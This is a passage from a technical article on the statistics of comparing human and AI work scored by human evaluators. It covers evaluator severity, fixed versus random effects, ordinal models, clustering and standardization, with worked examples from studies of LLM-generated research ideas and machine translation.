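The coefficients for text validity clearly did not grow by a common factor. The total human gap grew by a factor of about 1.25 on all four text criteria. Applying that factor to text validity would give coefficients of −0.30 for the expert AI and −0.62 for humans, but the published ones are −0.61 and −0.37. Most of the discrepancy comes from the tripled coefficient on text length. Neither rescaling nor having too few scores per evaluator would normally shrink a coefficient or change its sign. The human coefficient for text validity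 and the expert AI coefficient for the validity of uses therefore need another explanation, such as noise or an uneven draw of outputs.

Passing the check doesn't rule out bias, because an uneven assignment of evaluators could happen to change two coefficients by similar proportions. Growth by itself also doesn't show that harsh evaluators scored more of one agent's work. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* points out that the coefficient without constants combines shrinkage with any confounding, which can push it in either direction.

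### Ways to separate bias from rescaling

The simplest remedy is to run a linear regression with evaluator fixed effects alongside the ordered logit. Its coefficients are in points on the original scale, so their unit stays the same when fixed effects are added, and the incidental parameters problem doesn't affect them. For example, the expert AI's drawings averaged 0.99 points higher for validity than the plain AI's. If every evaluator scored five drawings by each agent, adding a constant for each evaluator to a linear regression without the pixel control would leave that gap at exactly 0.99, whereas the ordered logit coefficient grew by 20%. The drawback is that a linear regression treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

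A researcher can instead keep the ordered logit and convert its coefficients into *average marginal effects*. For each output, the model predicts the probability of, say, a 5 if agent A had made it and if agent B had made it. The average marginal effect is the average difference between these two probabilities. In the two-evaluator example, it is 11 percentage points with or without the constants, although the coefficient is 1 with them and 0.45 without them. If adding the constants also changes the average marginal effect, rescaling alone doesn't explain the change.

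Each category has its own average marginal effect, so reporting them takes more space. Calculating them also requires an estimate of each evaluator's constant. *probitfe and logitfe* (2016), which describes bias corrections for two-category models, finds that in large samples the bias in average effects is small compared with their standard errors, unlike the bias in the coefficients. Researchers still have to decide what to do with evaluators who gave only top scores. The model predicts no effect for them, so dropping them makes the average effect too large.

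*Conditional estimators* solve the incidental parameters problem by never estimating the constants. They use the same logic that gave the right answer of 1 for the 200 evaluators. Given that someone called a certain number of outputs good, severity no longer matters, and only the choice of outputs is informative. Baetschmann, Staub and Winkelmann (2015), in *Consistent estimation of the fixed effects ordered logit model*, extend this to scales with more than two categories. Their recommended method, "blow-up and cluster", works as follows for scores from 0 to 5:

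1. Make five copies of the data.
2. In the first copy, record whether each score is at least 1. In the second, record whether it is at least 2, and so on up to 5.
3. Fit one conditional logit to all five copies together, comparing outputs only within the same evaluator and copy.
4. Cluster the standard errors by evaluator, because the copies repeat the same judgments.

In 1,000 simulated data sets with 500 people, three scores each and five categories, the method's average estimates were 1.00 and 1.01, when both true coefficients were 1. An older and widely used method, which picks one cutoff for each person, gave 0.92 and 0.86. With ten categories, its estimates fell to 0.88 and 0.80. The older method underestimates the coefficients because it uses a person's own scores to choose the cutoff, so the noise in a score also affects the cutoff for that score.

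The blow-up method has drawbacks too. It drops any evaluator who gives every output the same score, even if that score is a 3. It can't produce average marginal effects because it doesn't estimate the constants and thresholds, although it can give the effect for a typical case. It also assumes logistic noise. In further simulations, Baetschmann and colleagues found that it worked well with normal and moderately skewed noise but broke down when the noise could take only two values. Nor does it undo the rescaling. Its coefficients still describe gaps within one evaluator's scores, so they will normally be larger than those from a regression that ignores evaluators.

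A *random-effects ordered model* estimates a single variance for all the evaluators' constants. This avoids most of the incidental parameters problem and keeps evaluators who gave only top scores. Researchers can also use the variance in the approximation to work out how much growth to expect from rescaling. But the model assumes a distribution for severity and assumes that severity is unrelated to which agents an evaluator scored.

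The sociologists Kristian Karlson, Anders Holm and Richard Breen proposed a method for separating rescaling from confounding. To use it here, a researcher regresses each evaluator's dummy variable on the agent variables and keeps the residuals, the part of the dummy that the agents don't predict. The researcher then fits one ordered logit with the evaluator dummies and another with the residuals instead. Both models fit the scores equally well, so their coefficients have the same unit, and any difference between their agent coefficients comes from which evaluators scored which agents. The difference is zero if each evaluator scored equal numbers of outputs by every agent. But both models still estimate a constant for every evaluator, so too few scores per evaluator will inflate both sets of agent coefficients.

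### Can we treat scores as numbers?

The linear remedy assumes that it makes sense to average ranked categories, which researchers have long disputed. The psychologists Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke argued in 2018 that it often doesn't. According to Syiem and Velloso, Liddell and Kruschke showed that treating ranks as numbers can lead researchers to detect effects that don't exist, miss real ones and even reverse the order of two groups.

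A reversal can happen when one agent's work varies more than another's. Suppose the hidden quality of human stories averages 5 with a standard deviation of 4, and that of AI stories averages 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Evaluators round these values to a whole number from 1 to 5, so everything above 5 becomes a 5. If both distributions are normal, the human stories' ratings average about 3.7 and the AI stories' about 4.5. This cap lowers the ratings of the best human stories, while most of the bad ones keep ratings close to their hidden quality, so the AI stories get a higher average rating despite their lower average quality.

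The numbers are extreme, but Maltese and colleagues did find that human work generally varied more than AI work. An ordinary ordered logit would also put the AI stories ahead, because it assumes the same noise variance for every agent. To avoid this, the model would have to estimate a separate spread for each agent.

*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) argues that before choosing between linear and ordinal models, researchers should check whether one whole distribution lies above the other, meaning that one agent has at least as large a share of ratings at or above every cutoff. Neither agent does in the example, because about 55% of human stories get a 5, compared with 50% of AI stories, but 19% of human stories get a 1 and almost no AI stories do. A reader looking for one outstanding story and an editor who wants to avoid bad ones could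 reasonably choose different agents. No single coefficient would show this trade-off, whether the model is linear or ordinal.

By contrast, *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) argues that equal steps between categories may be implausible, but steps derived from how often people use each category are implausible too. It also argues that simulations can't settle the matter, because if researchers generate data from a hidden normal score, the model that assumes such a score will fit best. The article concerns factor analysis, which looks for common dimensions behind several questions, so it doesn't resolve the problem of reversed averages.

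Its point about simulations does apply to *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021). Howcroft and Rieser fitted ordinal models to ratings of machine-generated text, simulated new experiments from those models and counted how often each type of analysis detected a real difference between two systems. An ordinal model with 50 texts per system detected differences about as often as a linear model with 100. That is a large advantage, but the simulated scores came from the same kind of ordinal model that performed better. The linear model's disadvantage may be smaller on real scores, particularly if few of them are at the ends of the scale.

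In a sample of 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference on human–computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso counted 527 tests of ranked data, 319 of which treated the ranks as numbers. Almost half of those 319 were tests that researchers often choose because they seem to avoid doing so. Syiem and Velloso favor ordinal models. They report that researchers broadly agree that answers to a single question should not be treated as numbers, but still disagree about averages over several questions. By that standard, the case for a linear model is stronger for Doshi and Hauser's indexes, which average three ratings each, than for the single scores in the creativity study.

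Researchers can also publish both linear and ordinal results. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of ratings of video captions, does this for its three main models and reports how many answers fell at the ends of its seven-point scale. Neither the lowest nor the highest quality score made up more than 21% of the ratings in any condition, but the top score for how well viewers understood the captions reached 37%, so a linear model is riskier for that measure. In a comparison of humans and AI, running both regressions with and without evaluator constants would show whether a larger logit coefficient goes with a larger gap in points.

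## Should evaluators be treated as fixed or random?

Fixed effects are safer when harsh evaluators may have scored more of one agent's work, while random effects are more precise when outputs were randomly assigned to evaluators. In a linear model, a researcher can avoid most of this trade-off by adding one variable. Both approaches can still miss the uncertainty from sampling the outputs, which often matters more. A different sample of stories or ideas would have given a different gap between AI and human scores.

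### What each approach assumes

Fixed effects assume nothing about how severity is distributed, and they work even if severity is related to which agents an evaluator scored.

A random-effects model assumes a distribution, usually a normal one, and requires severity to be unrelated to the mix of agents each evaluator scored. In return, it can use the whole panel to improve its estimate for each person. Suppose an evaluator's *n* scores average one point below what a typical evaluator would have given. The model estimates that person's severity not as 1 but as

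$$\frac{n\sigma^2_s}{n\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_e}$$

where σ²_s is the variance of severity and σ²_e is the variance of the noise. If both variances are 1, the estimate is 0.5 for someone who gave one score, 0.8 for someone who gave four and 0.99 for someone who gave 100. Statisticians call this pull toward the average *shrinkage*. It makes sense because one low score could easily be noise, but a hundred low scores could not.

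Where the within estimator subtracts each evaluator's whole mean, a random-effects model in effect subtracts only a fraction of it:

$$\theta = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_e}{\sigma^2_e + n\sigma^2_s}}$$

If evaluators don't differ in severity, the fraction is zero and the estimate is the plain difference in averages. With both variances equal to 1, the fraction is 55% for four scores per evaluator and 70% for ten. As the number of scores per evaluator grows, the fraction approaches 100% and the estimate approaches the fixed-effects estimate.

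### What random effects gain and risk

Random effects help most when each evaluator gives few scores. In the earlier example, where 100 people each scored two outputs drawn at random, the standard error was 0.20 both for the raw gap and with fixed effects. A random-effects model would reduce it to 0.17. The model relies mainly on the 50 or so people who scored both agents, but it also uses some information from those who scored two outputs by the same agent, who contribute nothing to the fixed-effects estimate of the gap.

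Treating evaluators as random can bias the estimated gap. In the example where lenient evaluators gave 80% of agent A's scores and harsh ones gave 80% of B's, the true gap was 0.5 points in B's favor, but the raw gap was 0.7 points in A's favor. If each evaluator gave ten scores and both variances were known to be 1, a random-effects model would estimate the gap at 0.34 points in B's favor. With 50 scores each, the estimate would be 0.46. The model removes most of the bias, but some remains because it still gives a little weight to the comparison between lenient and harsh evaluators.

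This bias is small if every evaluator scores a similar mix of agents. The Incidental Economist's *Fixed vs. random effects. (Or, how to have fun at a party.)* quotes a rule from the political scientists Clark and Linzer: when the variable of interest varies mostly within units, the choice between fixed and random effects matters only if that variable is extremely highly correlated with the units' constants. Here the units are evaluators, and the variable is whether an AI made the output.

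Random-effects models can also include evaluator traits such as expertise, which fixed effects absorb. But the coefficient on expertise comes from comparing different people, so it can reflect any other difference between experts and novices.

Random effects are much less attractive when there are only a few evaluators. The amount of shrinkage depends on the estimate of how much severity varies between evaluators, and a panel of three or four experts gives a very poor estimate of this, as the wide interval in Kishore's simulation showed.

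A common argument for random effects is that they support claims about new evaluators. When evaluators score both agents, their severity cancels out of the gap, so claims about the gap for new evaluators depend on whether it varies from person to person. In a model with only a random constant per evaluator, the gap is the same for everyone. Letting the gap vary requires a *random slope*, which is a separate gap for each evaluator, drawn from a distribution.

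Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, imagine a test of two cat foods in which a month of trials gives 56 meals from only seven cats. Some cats eat more than others, and a random intercept accounts for that. But cats may also differ in which recipe they prefer, which requires a random slope, and we learn little about other cats' preferences from eight meals by the same cat. In their simulations, models without random slopes could have "catastrophically high" rates of false positives.

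Even with random slopes, the model generalizes only to people like those in the study. Ratings from a panel of Strasbourg students, for example, don't show how publishers would score the same stories.

### The Hausman test and Mundlak's variable

In 1978, the economist Jerry Hausman proposed a test for choosing between the two approaches. If severity is unrelated to the mix of agents, both estimates should be close to the true gap. If it is related, only the fixed-effects estimate should be. The test therefore measures how far apart they are:

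$$H = \frac{(\hat\beta_{FE} - \hat\beta_{RE})^2}{\text{Var}(\hat\beta_{FE}) - \text{Var}(\hat\beta_{RE})}$$

An *H* above 3.84 rejects random effects at the 5% level. Suppose the example with 80–20 splits and ten scores per evaluator has 20 evaluators. The estimates of 0.50 and 0.34 differ by 0.16, and this difference has a standard error of only 0.039, which gives an *H* of about 17. The standard error is so small because both estimates come from nearly the same data and share most of their noise. Judged only by their separate standard errors, 0.177 and 0.172, the two estimates would look consistent with each other.

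Yair Mundlak, who had given each farmer a dummy variable in 1961, published another solution in 1978. It adds each evaluator's mean exposure to the random-effects model, meaning the share of AI outputs among the works that person scored:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \beta D_j + \gamma \bar{D}_i + u_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *u* is the evaluator's random constant. The AI dummy *D* varies partly within evaluators and partly between them. Once the model includes each evaluator's mean of *D*, only the variation within evaluators determines β, so β equals the fixed-effects estimate exactly. The coefficient γ is the gap measured between evaluators minus the gap measured within them. Testing whether γ is zero serves the same purpose as the Hausman test. In the 80–20 example, γ is −3.3 because people who scored more of B's work were harsher.

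*Explaining Fixed Effects* (Bell and Jones, 2014) describes the bias of random effects as ordinary omitted-variable bias, which adding Mundlak's variable removes. *Fixed and random effects models* (Bell, Fairbrother and Jones, 2019) recommends a version of the random-effects model with this variable as the starting point for all analyses of grouped data. It gives the fixed-effects estimate of the gap and still allows evaluator traits and random slopes. In the 2019 paper's simulations, leaving out random slopes could make standard errors too small, while wrongly assuming normally distributed constants caused only modest bias. In an ordered logit, Mundlak's variable reproduces the fixed-effects estimate only approximately.

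A Hausman test that fails to reject random effects is weak evidence in their favor. For the usefulness of stories by writers with up to five AI ideas, the earlier calculation gave a gap of 0.54 within evaluators and about 0.03 between them. These figures imply an *H* of about 2, so the test would not reject random effects. The two gaps differ by half a point, but the comparison between evaluators is too noisy for the test to detect that difference. Random assignment is a better reason than the test to trust random effects in that study. The Incidental Economist reports that two simulation papers found the Hausman test frequently unhelpful.

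### Outputs are also a sample

Suppose researchers want to know whether people recognize nouns faster than verbs. They choose ten of each and time 50 people on all 20 words. If the ten nouns happen to be unusually familiar, nearly everyone will respond to them faster. Testing another 500 people would make the difference look more certain, but it would still come from how familiar those ten nouns are.

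In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers treated participants as a sample from a population but treated the words as if no others existed. Barr and colleagues describe how his paper changed standard practice in the psychology of language. Clark's own remedy combined two conventional test statistics, *F*₁ from an analysis across participants and *F*₂ from an analysis across words:

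$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

If the *F* values from the by-person and by-item tests are both 6, each is significant in a large study, but min *F*′ is 3, which is not significant. Many journals still accepted a result if it passed both tests separately. Barr and colleagues found that this rule produces more false positives the more an effect varies across people and items.

Their predecessors had reasons for not insisting on Clark's version, min *F*′. Forster and Dickinson simulated the tests in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) and found that min *F*′ was very conservative when items differed little, or when participants differed little in their response to the treatment. They also found that using only one of the tests could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

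Mixed models later allowed a single analysis to include both sources of variation as *crossed random effects*. Judd, Westfall and Kenny brought this approach to social psychology, where the usual items are photographs of faces rather than words, in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). They demonstrated it on several well-known data sets and warned of substantial bias in analyses that ignore either people or items.

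Comparisons of human and AI work have the same structure, with evaluators corresponding to participants, outputs to words, and agents to word types. Evaluator fixed effects don't solve the problem, because each output's own deviation stays in the error. Treating outputs as fixed is reasonable for finding out which of these 40 stories readers prefer, but not for finding out whether an AI model writes better stories than people do.

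Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, discuss controlling item differences by matching or counterbalancing. For example, having humans and an AI model write on the same topics can help because differences between topics then affect both, although two stories on the same topic will still differ.

### How uncertain is the gap?

Suppose *R* evaluators all score *m* outputs from each of two agents. Severity cancels, which leaves three sources of error in the gap:

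$$\text{variance of the gap} = \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{output}}}{m} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{R} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{mR}$$

The output variance measures how much one agent's outputs differ in quality, and the interaction variance measures how much evaluators differ in their taste for an agent. Everything else goes into the residual. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives an equivalent formula that codes the conditions differently.

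Suppose the three variances are 0.5, 0.1 and 1, with 20 outputs per agent and ten evaluators. The variance of the gap is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08, so the standard error is 0.28. An analysis that treats all 400 scores as independent after removing output and interaction effects would include only the last term, giving a standard error of 0.10. If the agents were equally good, the gap would then appear significant about 49% of the time instead of 5%.

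Collecting more of one thing helps only up to a point:

| Outputs per agent | Evaluators | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 20 | unlimited | 0.22 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.22 |
| unlimited | 10 | 0.14 |

Here, doubling the number of outputs helps as much as recruiting unlimited evaluators. Judd and colleagues warn that when items are few or highly variable, a study's chance of detecting a real difference may stay far below 100% however many people take part. They cite a review of research on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge.

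They also show that, for the same number of responses per person, giving each person different items always provides more statistical power than giving everyone the same ones. If each of the ten evaluators scored a separate set of 20 outputs from each agent, evaluator severity would still cancel out of the comparison, and the standard error would fall from 0.28 to 0.19. The evaluators would do no extra work, but the researchers would need 200 outputs per agent.

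### Clustering by evaluator, by output and both ways

Clustered standard errors can account for the same sources of variation without a mixed model. The ordinary formula squares each score's residual separately. A clustered formula first adds the residuals within each cluster, such as one evaluator's scores, and then squares the total, so it accounts for errors that share a direction within a cluster. Clustering changes the standard error but not the estimated gap.

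In the example with ten evaluators and 20 outputs per agent, clustering by evaluator accounts for the interaction and the residual and gives about 0.17. Clustering by output accounts for differences between outputs and the residual and gives about 0.24. *Two-way clustering* combines them:

$$V_{\text{two-way}} = V_{\text{evaluator}} + V_{\text{output}} - V_{\text{score}}$$

The last term treats every score as its own cluster and removes what the other two terms both include. The result is close to the correct 0.28. The method needs a reasonable number of clusters of each kind, and with only ten evaluators it tends to give standard errors that are too small.

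Clustering by evaluator can still be necessary with evaluator fixed effects, because evaluators can differ in how much better they think one agent is than another, and that difference affects all of their scores.

Doshi and Hauser's story study shows why the choice of cluster matters. They assigned access to AI ideas by writer, and each writer wrote one story, but they clustered by evaluator. They therefore calculated standard errors as if the 12 or so scores of each story were independent evidence about the effect of AI access. But if some writers in one group were unusually talented, all the evaluators who read their stories would have given higher scores.

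The published results don't include the variance between stories, but we can see how much it would matter. If differences between stories account for a share ρ of the variance in scores, the correct variance of the gap is roughly

$$1 + (12 - 1)\rho$$

times the published one. With a share of 10%, standard errors would be about 45% larger. This isn't an extreme assumption, since a single student's scores in the poetry study had a reliability of about 0.12. In the main analysis, the gains from up to five ideas would remain significant for both novelty and usefulness, but neither gain from a single idea would.

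Clustering by story as well as by evaluator would have solved this. Averaging each story's scores and comparing the 293 averages would also have solved it, but would have lost the precision gained from evaluator fixed effects.

### Research ideas by people and by an AI model

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) analyzed one set of scores in several ways, so readers can see what each choice changes. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. The study used 49 of the system's top-ranked ideas and 49 that Chenglei Si picked by hand from its output. About a third of the hand-picked ideas were also in the first set.

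All three groups covered the same mix of topics, and a language model rewrote every idea in the same style. The 79 evaluators then gave 298 reviews without knowing who or what had produced each idea. Two to four evaluators reviewed each idea, and every evaluator scored at least one human idea and one AI idea. All scores were on a scale of 1 to 10.

These are the results for the AI's own top-ranked ideas compared with human ideas:

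| Unit of analysis | Novelty gap | Standard error | p | Excitement gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.80 | 0.23 | below 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Ideas | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Evaluators | 0.94 | not published | below 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Mixed model | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

The analysis of reviews treats every review as independent, so it doesn't account for repeated evaluators or repeated ideas. The analysis of ideas averages the scores for each idea, which allows for some ideas being better than others. In this analysis, the gap in excitement is no longer significant.

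In their analysis of evaluators, Si and colleagues subtracted each person's average score for human ideas from the same person's average for AI ideas. This removes differences in severity, as fixed effects do, but gives everyone equal weight, however many ideas they scored. The 70 people who scored both kinds rated AI ideas 0.94 points higher for novelty on average. The analysis allows for differences in people's opinions of AI work, but it doesn't account for several of them scoring the same ideas.

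The mixed model includes random effects for both evaluators and ideas, and lets the gap between AI and human ideas vary across the seven topics. For novelty, the variance between evaluators was 0.80, about twice the 0.41 between ideas. For overall quality, it was 1.07, about four times the 0.26 between ideas. These large differences in severity did not favor one group, because each evaluator scored a balanced mix. However, the model does not let the gap vary across evaluators, so it omits the random slopes that Barr and colleagues consider essential.

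Si and colleagues conclude that AI ideas scored higher for novelty in every analysis. The estimates support this, but the mixed model's evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The p-values for reviews and ideas are about five times what the published averages and standard deviations imply, which matches a correction for testing five outcomes. The mixed model's p-values are uncorrected. Correcting them the same way would raise the novelty p-value from 0.023 to about 0.12 for ideas the AI chose and from 0.003 to about 0.015 for the hand-picked ideas. A reader who regards novelty as the main hypothesis from the start may reasonably skip the correction.

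The mixed model was also the only analysis to find a significant gap in expected effectiveness, of 0.31. The gap's standard error was 0.14, compared with about 0.22 in the analysis that treated every review as independent. A model that allows for more sources of variation should rarely be so much more precise here, so this result deserves some suspicion.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

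*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the AI ideas led to better research. The study randomly assigned ideas to researchers within their preferred topics. Forty-three people completed projects, 19 based on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas, and each spent about 100 hours running experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 evaluators then gave 181 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from.

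The choice of unit changed the result even more here. When each review counted as a separate data point, human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality. When Si and colleagues used one average per idea, they found no significant difference on any of the four outcomes they tested. The gap in overall quality was almost the same in both analyses, 0.59 and 0.56 points, but 43 ideas provide much less evidence than 181 reviews seem to.

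The review-level tests were also one-sided, checking only for a human advantage, while the idea-level tests checked for a difference in either direction. This contributes little to the contrast, because all four review-level results remain significant when recalculated as two-sided.

They also compared each idea's scores before and after the project. AI ideas lost significantly more on every outcome:

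| Outcome | AI lead before | AI lead after | Extra loss for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.87 | −0.17 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 1.25 | −0.59 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 1.17 | −0.66 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 0.79 | −0.56 | 1.35 |

Subtracting an idea's earlier score is similar to including a fixed effect for each output. Si and colleagues say the subtraction removes variation in idea quality and so gives clearer results.

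But they also report that scores before and after the project were only weakly correlated in most cases, and subtracting one weakly correlated score from another adds noise. The clearer results probably come from a larger difference instead, since the extra loss adds the AI's earlier lead to its later deficit. For novelty, the earlier lead makes up more than four fifths of the extra loss. The comparison is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage once people carried them out, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas led to better research.

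## What if evaluators use the scale differently?

An evaluator fixed effect moves all of one person's scores up or down by the same amount, but it can't stretch them apart or squeeze them together. If some evaluators use the whole scale and others stay near the middle, this equation describes their scores better:

$$Y_{ij} = \alpha_i + b_i\,\theta_j + \text{noise}$$

Here θ is the output's quality, α is the evaluator's constant and *b* is the factor by which the evaluator stretches the scale. The gap an evaluator reports between two agents is the true gap multiplied by *b*, and subtracting the evaluator's mean removes α but not *b*.

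If all evaluators agree about which agent is better, differences in how widely they spread their scores change the size of the average gap but not its direction. If they disagree, the people who spread their scores most can decide the result. Suppose two evaluators rate AI stories half a point above human ones, and a third rates them 2 points below. On average, AI is a third of a point behind. But if the standard deviation is 0.5 for each of the first two people's scores and 2 for the third's, each gap is one standard deviation, and two of the three favor AI. The third person may feel more strongly or may just use more of the scale, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

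Researchers can rescale each evaluator's scores, estimate how each evaluator uses the scale, or ask for comparisons instead of scores.

### Standardizing each evaluator's scores

To *standardize* scores, a researcher subtracts the evaluator's mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation of that evaluator's scores:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{Y_{ij} - \bar{Y}_i}{\text{SD}_i}$$

Machine-translation researchers have adjusted scores for evaluators' habits since at least 2006. WMT, a yearly competition between translation systems, began standardizing evaluators' 0-to-100 scores in 2017 and later used the results for its official rankings. *ELQA* (2022), a study of questions about the English language, also standardized scores to compare answers from three automatic systems with two human answers, because some evaluators might be more generous than others even if they ranked the systems the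 same way.

The method assumes that everyone saw outputs of similar quality. Suppose two equally severe evaluators happen to get different stories:

| Evaluator | Stories received | Scores | Mean | SD | Standardized scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | Weak | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 1 | −1, 0, 1 |

Standardizing has removed the real difference of 5 points. The weak story that scored 4 now ranks above the strong story that scored 7. If AI wrote all the strong stories and people wrote all the weak ones, the standardized gap between AI and human stories is zero. A regression with evaluator fixed effects can't produce an estimate from such data, so the researcher at least sees the problem.

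Milder imbalances shrink the gap. In the earlier example, lenient evaluators gave 80% of agent A's scores, harsh ones gave 80% of B's, and B was half a point better. If we subtract each evaluator's mean and then compare the agents' averages, the gap is only 0.32, even before dividing by the standard deviation. Lenient evaluators saw mostly A's work, so their means are closer to A's level, and subtracting them removes part of the difference between the agents. The within estimator avoids this by subtracting each evaluator's mean from the agent dummy as well. So a researcher who wants standardized scores should still include evaluator constants in the regression.

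Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, shows how much a standardized score depends on the evaluator's other scores. If an evaluator's scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, each 50 becomes 0. If they are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the 50 becomes 0.39, and if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100, it becomes −0.39.

She then tested whether this affected real rankings from 2018 to 2020. If standardizing corrected only for evaluators' habits, removing the human translations from the data should not change the order of the machine systems. When evaluators had scored isolated sentences, and nearly every batch included all the systems, the order changed in 4 of 21 rankings. When they had scored the sentences of whole documents in context, each batch covered fewer systems, and the order changed in 18 of 25. Many of these changes were swaps between two close systems. Keeping the human translations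 but lowering their scores also changed the rankings, so the loss of data was not the only cause. In one English–German ranking, dividing the human translations' scores by 1.5 left one machine system significantly ahead of another, and dividing them by 2 put it significantly behind.

### What standardizing cannot fix

Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, studied evaluators who had all scored the same 100 or so sentences, so differences in their scores could not come from the material. Among the evaluators of translations into Japanese, one never gave a score below 52, while most others gave some scores under 25. Another gave 53 sentences a score between 98 and 100, and nearly all the rest a score close to 67 or 33. Those clusters matched tick marks on the slider, and in earlier years, when the tick marks were in different places,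 the clusters were too.

Standardizing gives every evaluator the same mean and standard deviation but doesn't change the shape of their score distribution. An evaluator who uses only three levels still has a very different distribution from one who uses forty.

Standardizing each evaluator's scores can also magnify noise. One evaluator gave 100 scores, all between 83 and 87, with a standard deviation of about 0.78. After standardizing, a difference of one point on the slider, which may be only six pixels on a screen, becomes 1.3 standard deviations. The rescaling recovers useful information if this person was careful but cautious, but if they barely moved the slider, it gives their random movements as much weight as anyone else's opinion.

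An evaluator's standard deviation is a rough estimate when it comes from only a few scores. For someone who reads six stories, as in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, it would typically be off by about 30%. The standard deviation also includes the real difference between the agents. Suppose an evaluator scores equal numbers of outputs from two agents, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 1. A gap of 1 point becomes 0.89 after standardizing, but a gap of 4 points becomes only 1.79, and no standardized gap can exceed 2. Standardized gaps from studies with different agents are therefore hard to compare.

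One remedy is to have everyone score a shared set of outputs, then use each person's mean and standard deviation on that set to standardize the rest of their scores. The more outputs each person scores, the smaller the share of their work the shared set takes up. By Knowles and Lo's figures, the typical evaluator of translations into Chinese scored 3,600 other sentences, so a shared set of 100 would be about 3% of their work. For Japanese, the typical evaluator scored 800 others, so it would be 11%. Knowles warns that people may score differently when the mix of good and bad outputs changes, so the mean and standard deviation from the shared set may not fit the rest of their scores perfectly.

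In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested standardizing on nearly 140,000 ratings by 13 professional translators. They drew many simulated studies from these ratings and checked, for each pair of studies, whether every significant difference between two systems in one study had the same direction in the other. Standardizing made the rankings more stable. The benefit was usually modest when each evaluator had scored every system's translation of the same document, and larger when the work was unevenly divided. They recommend standardizing only "weakly", since it helps most in designs they advise against. They also caution that a stable ranking could still be wrong. This matters here because standardizing is also most likely to erase real differences when the work is unevenly divided.

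### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational testing uses a model that estimates severity and scale use together with the quality of the work. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which Linacre published in 1989, extends the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For output *j*, criterion *c* and evaluator *i*, it describes the odds of a score of *k* compared with a score one step lower:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score} = k)}{P(\text{score} = k-1)} = \theta_j - \delta_c - s_i - \tau_k$$

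θ is the output's quality, δ is the criterion's difficulty (it may be harder to score well on originality than on grammar), *s* is the evaluator's severity, and τ is the threshold for moving up to category *k*. All four are in *logits*, the units of log-odds. For example, if quality is 1, difficulty is 0, severity is 0.5 and the threshold for a 4 is −0.5, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1, so a 4 is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as a 3. For an evaluator with severity 1.5, the log-odds are 0, and the two scores are equally likely.

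The Rasch model resembles the ordered logit with evaluator constants. The main difference is that it compares neighboring categories, while the ordered logit compares all scores above a cutoff with all scores below it.

With the same thresholds for everyone, the model corrects only for severity. Replacing τ<sub>k</sub> with τ<sub>ik</sub> gives each evaluator their own thresholds, so it can also describe a preference for the middle of the scale. Suppose two evaluators have zero severity and score stories from 1 to 5 on a criterion of zero difficulty:

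| Evaluator | Thresholds | Expected score, average story (θ = 0) | Expected score, strong story (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Both evaluators see the same difference of 2 logits between the stories, but it becomes a 1.5-point difference in the first evaluator's ratings and a 1.0-point difference in the second's. The second evaluator's thresholds are farther apart, so a story has to be much better to get a 5. The strong story has a 57% chance of getting a 5 from the first evaluator and a 21% chance from the second. A model with separate thresholds for each evaluator can account for this difference in scale use, which a fixed effect can't do.

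Estimating personal thresholds takes more data. On a seven-point scale, severity and thresholds together require six numbers per evaluator instead of one. Estimating them from only a few scores per evaluator can distort the other results, as it can with the evaluator constants in an ordered logit.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the standard version also assumes that all evaluators are equally consistent and all criteria separate good work from bad equally well. *Generalized* versions relax these assumptions, for example by multiplying quality by a number specific to each evaluator, like the *b* in the first equation. Many of them assume that quality is normally distributed, which would poorly describe a study that mixes outputs from very strong and very weak agents.

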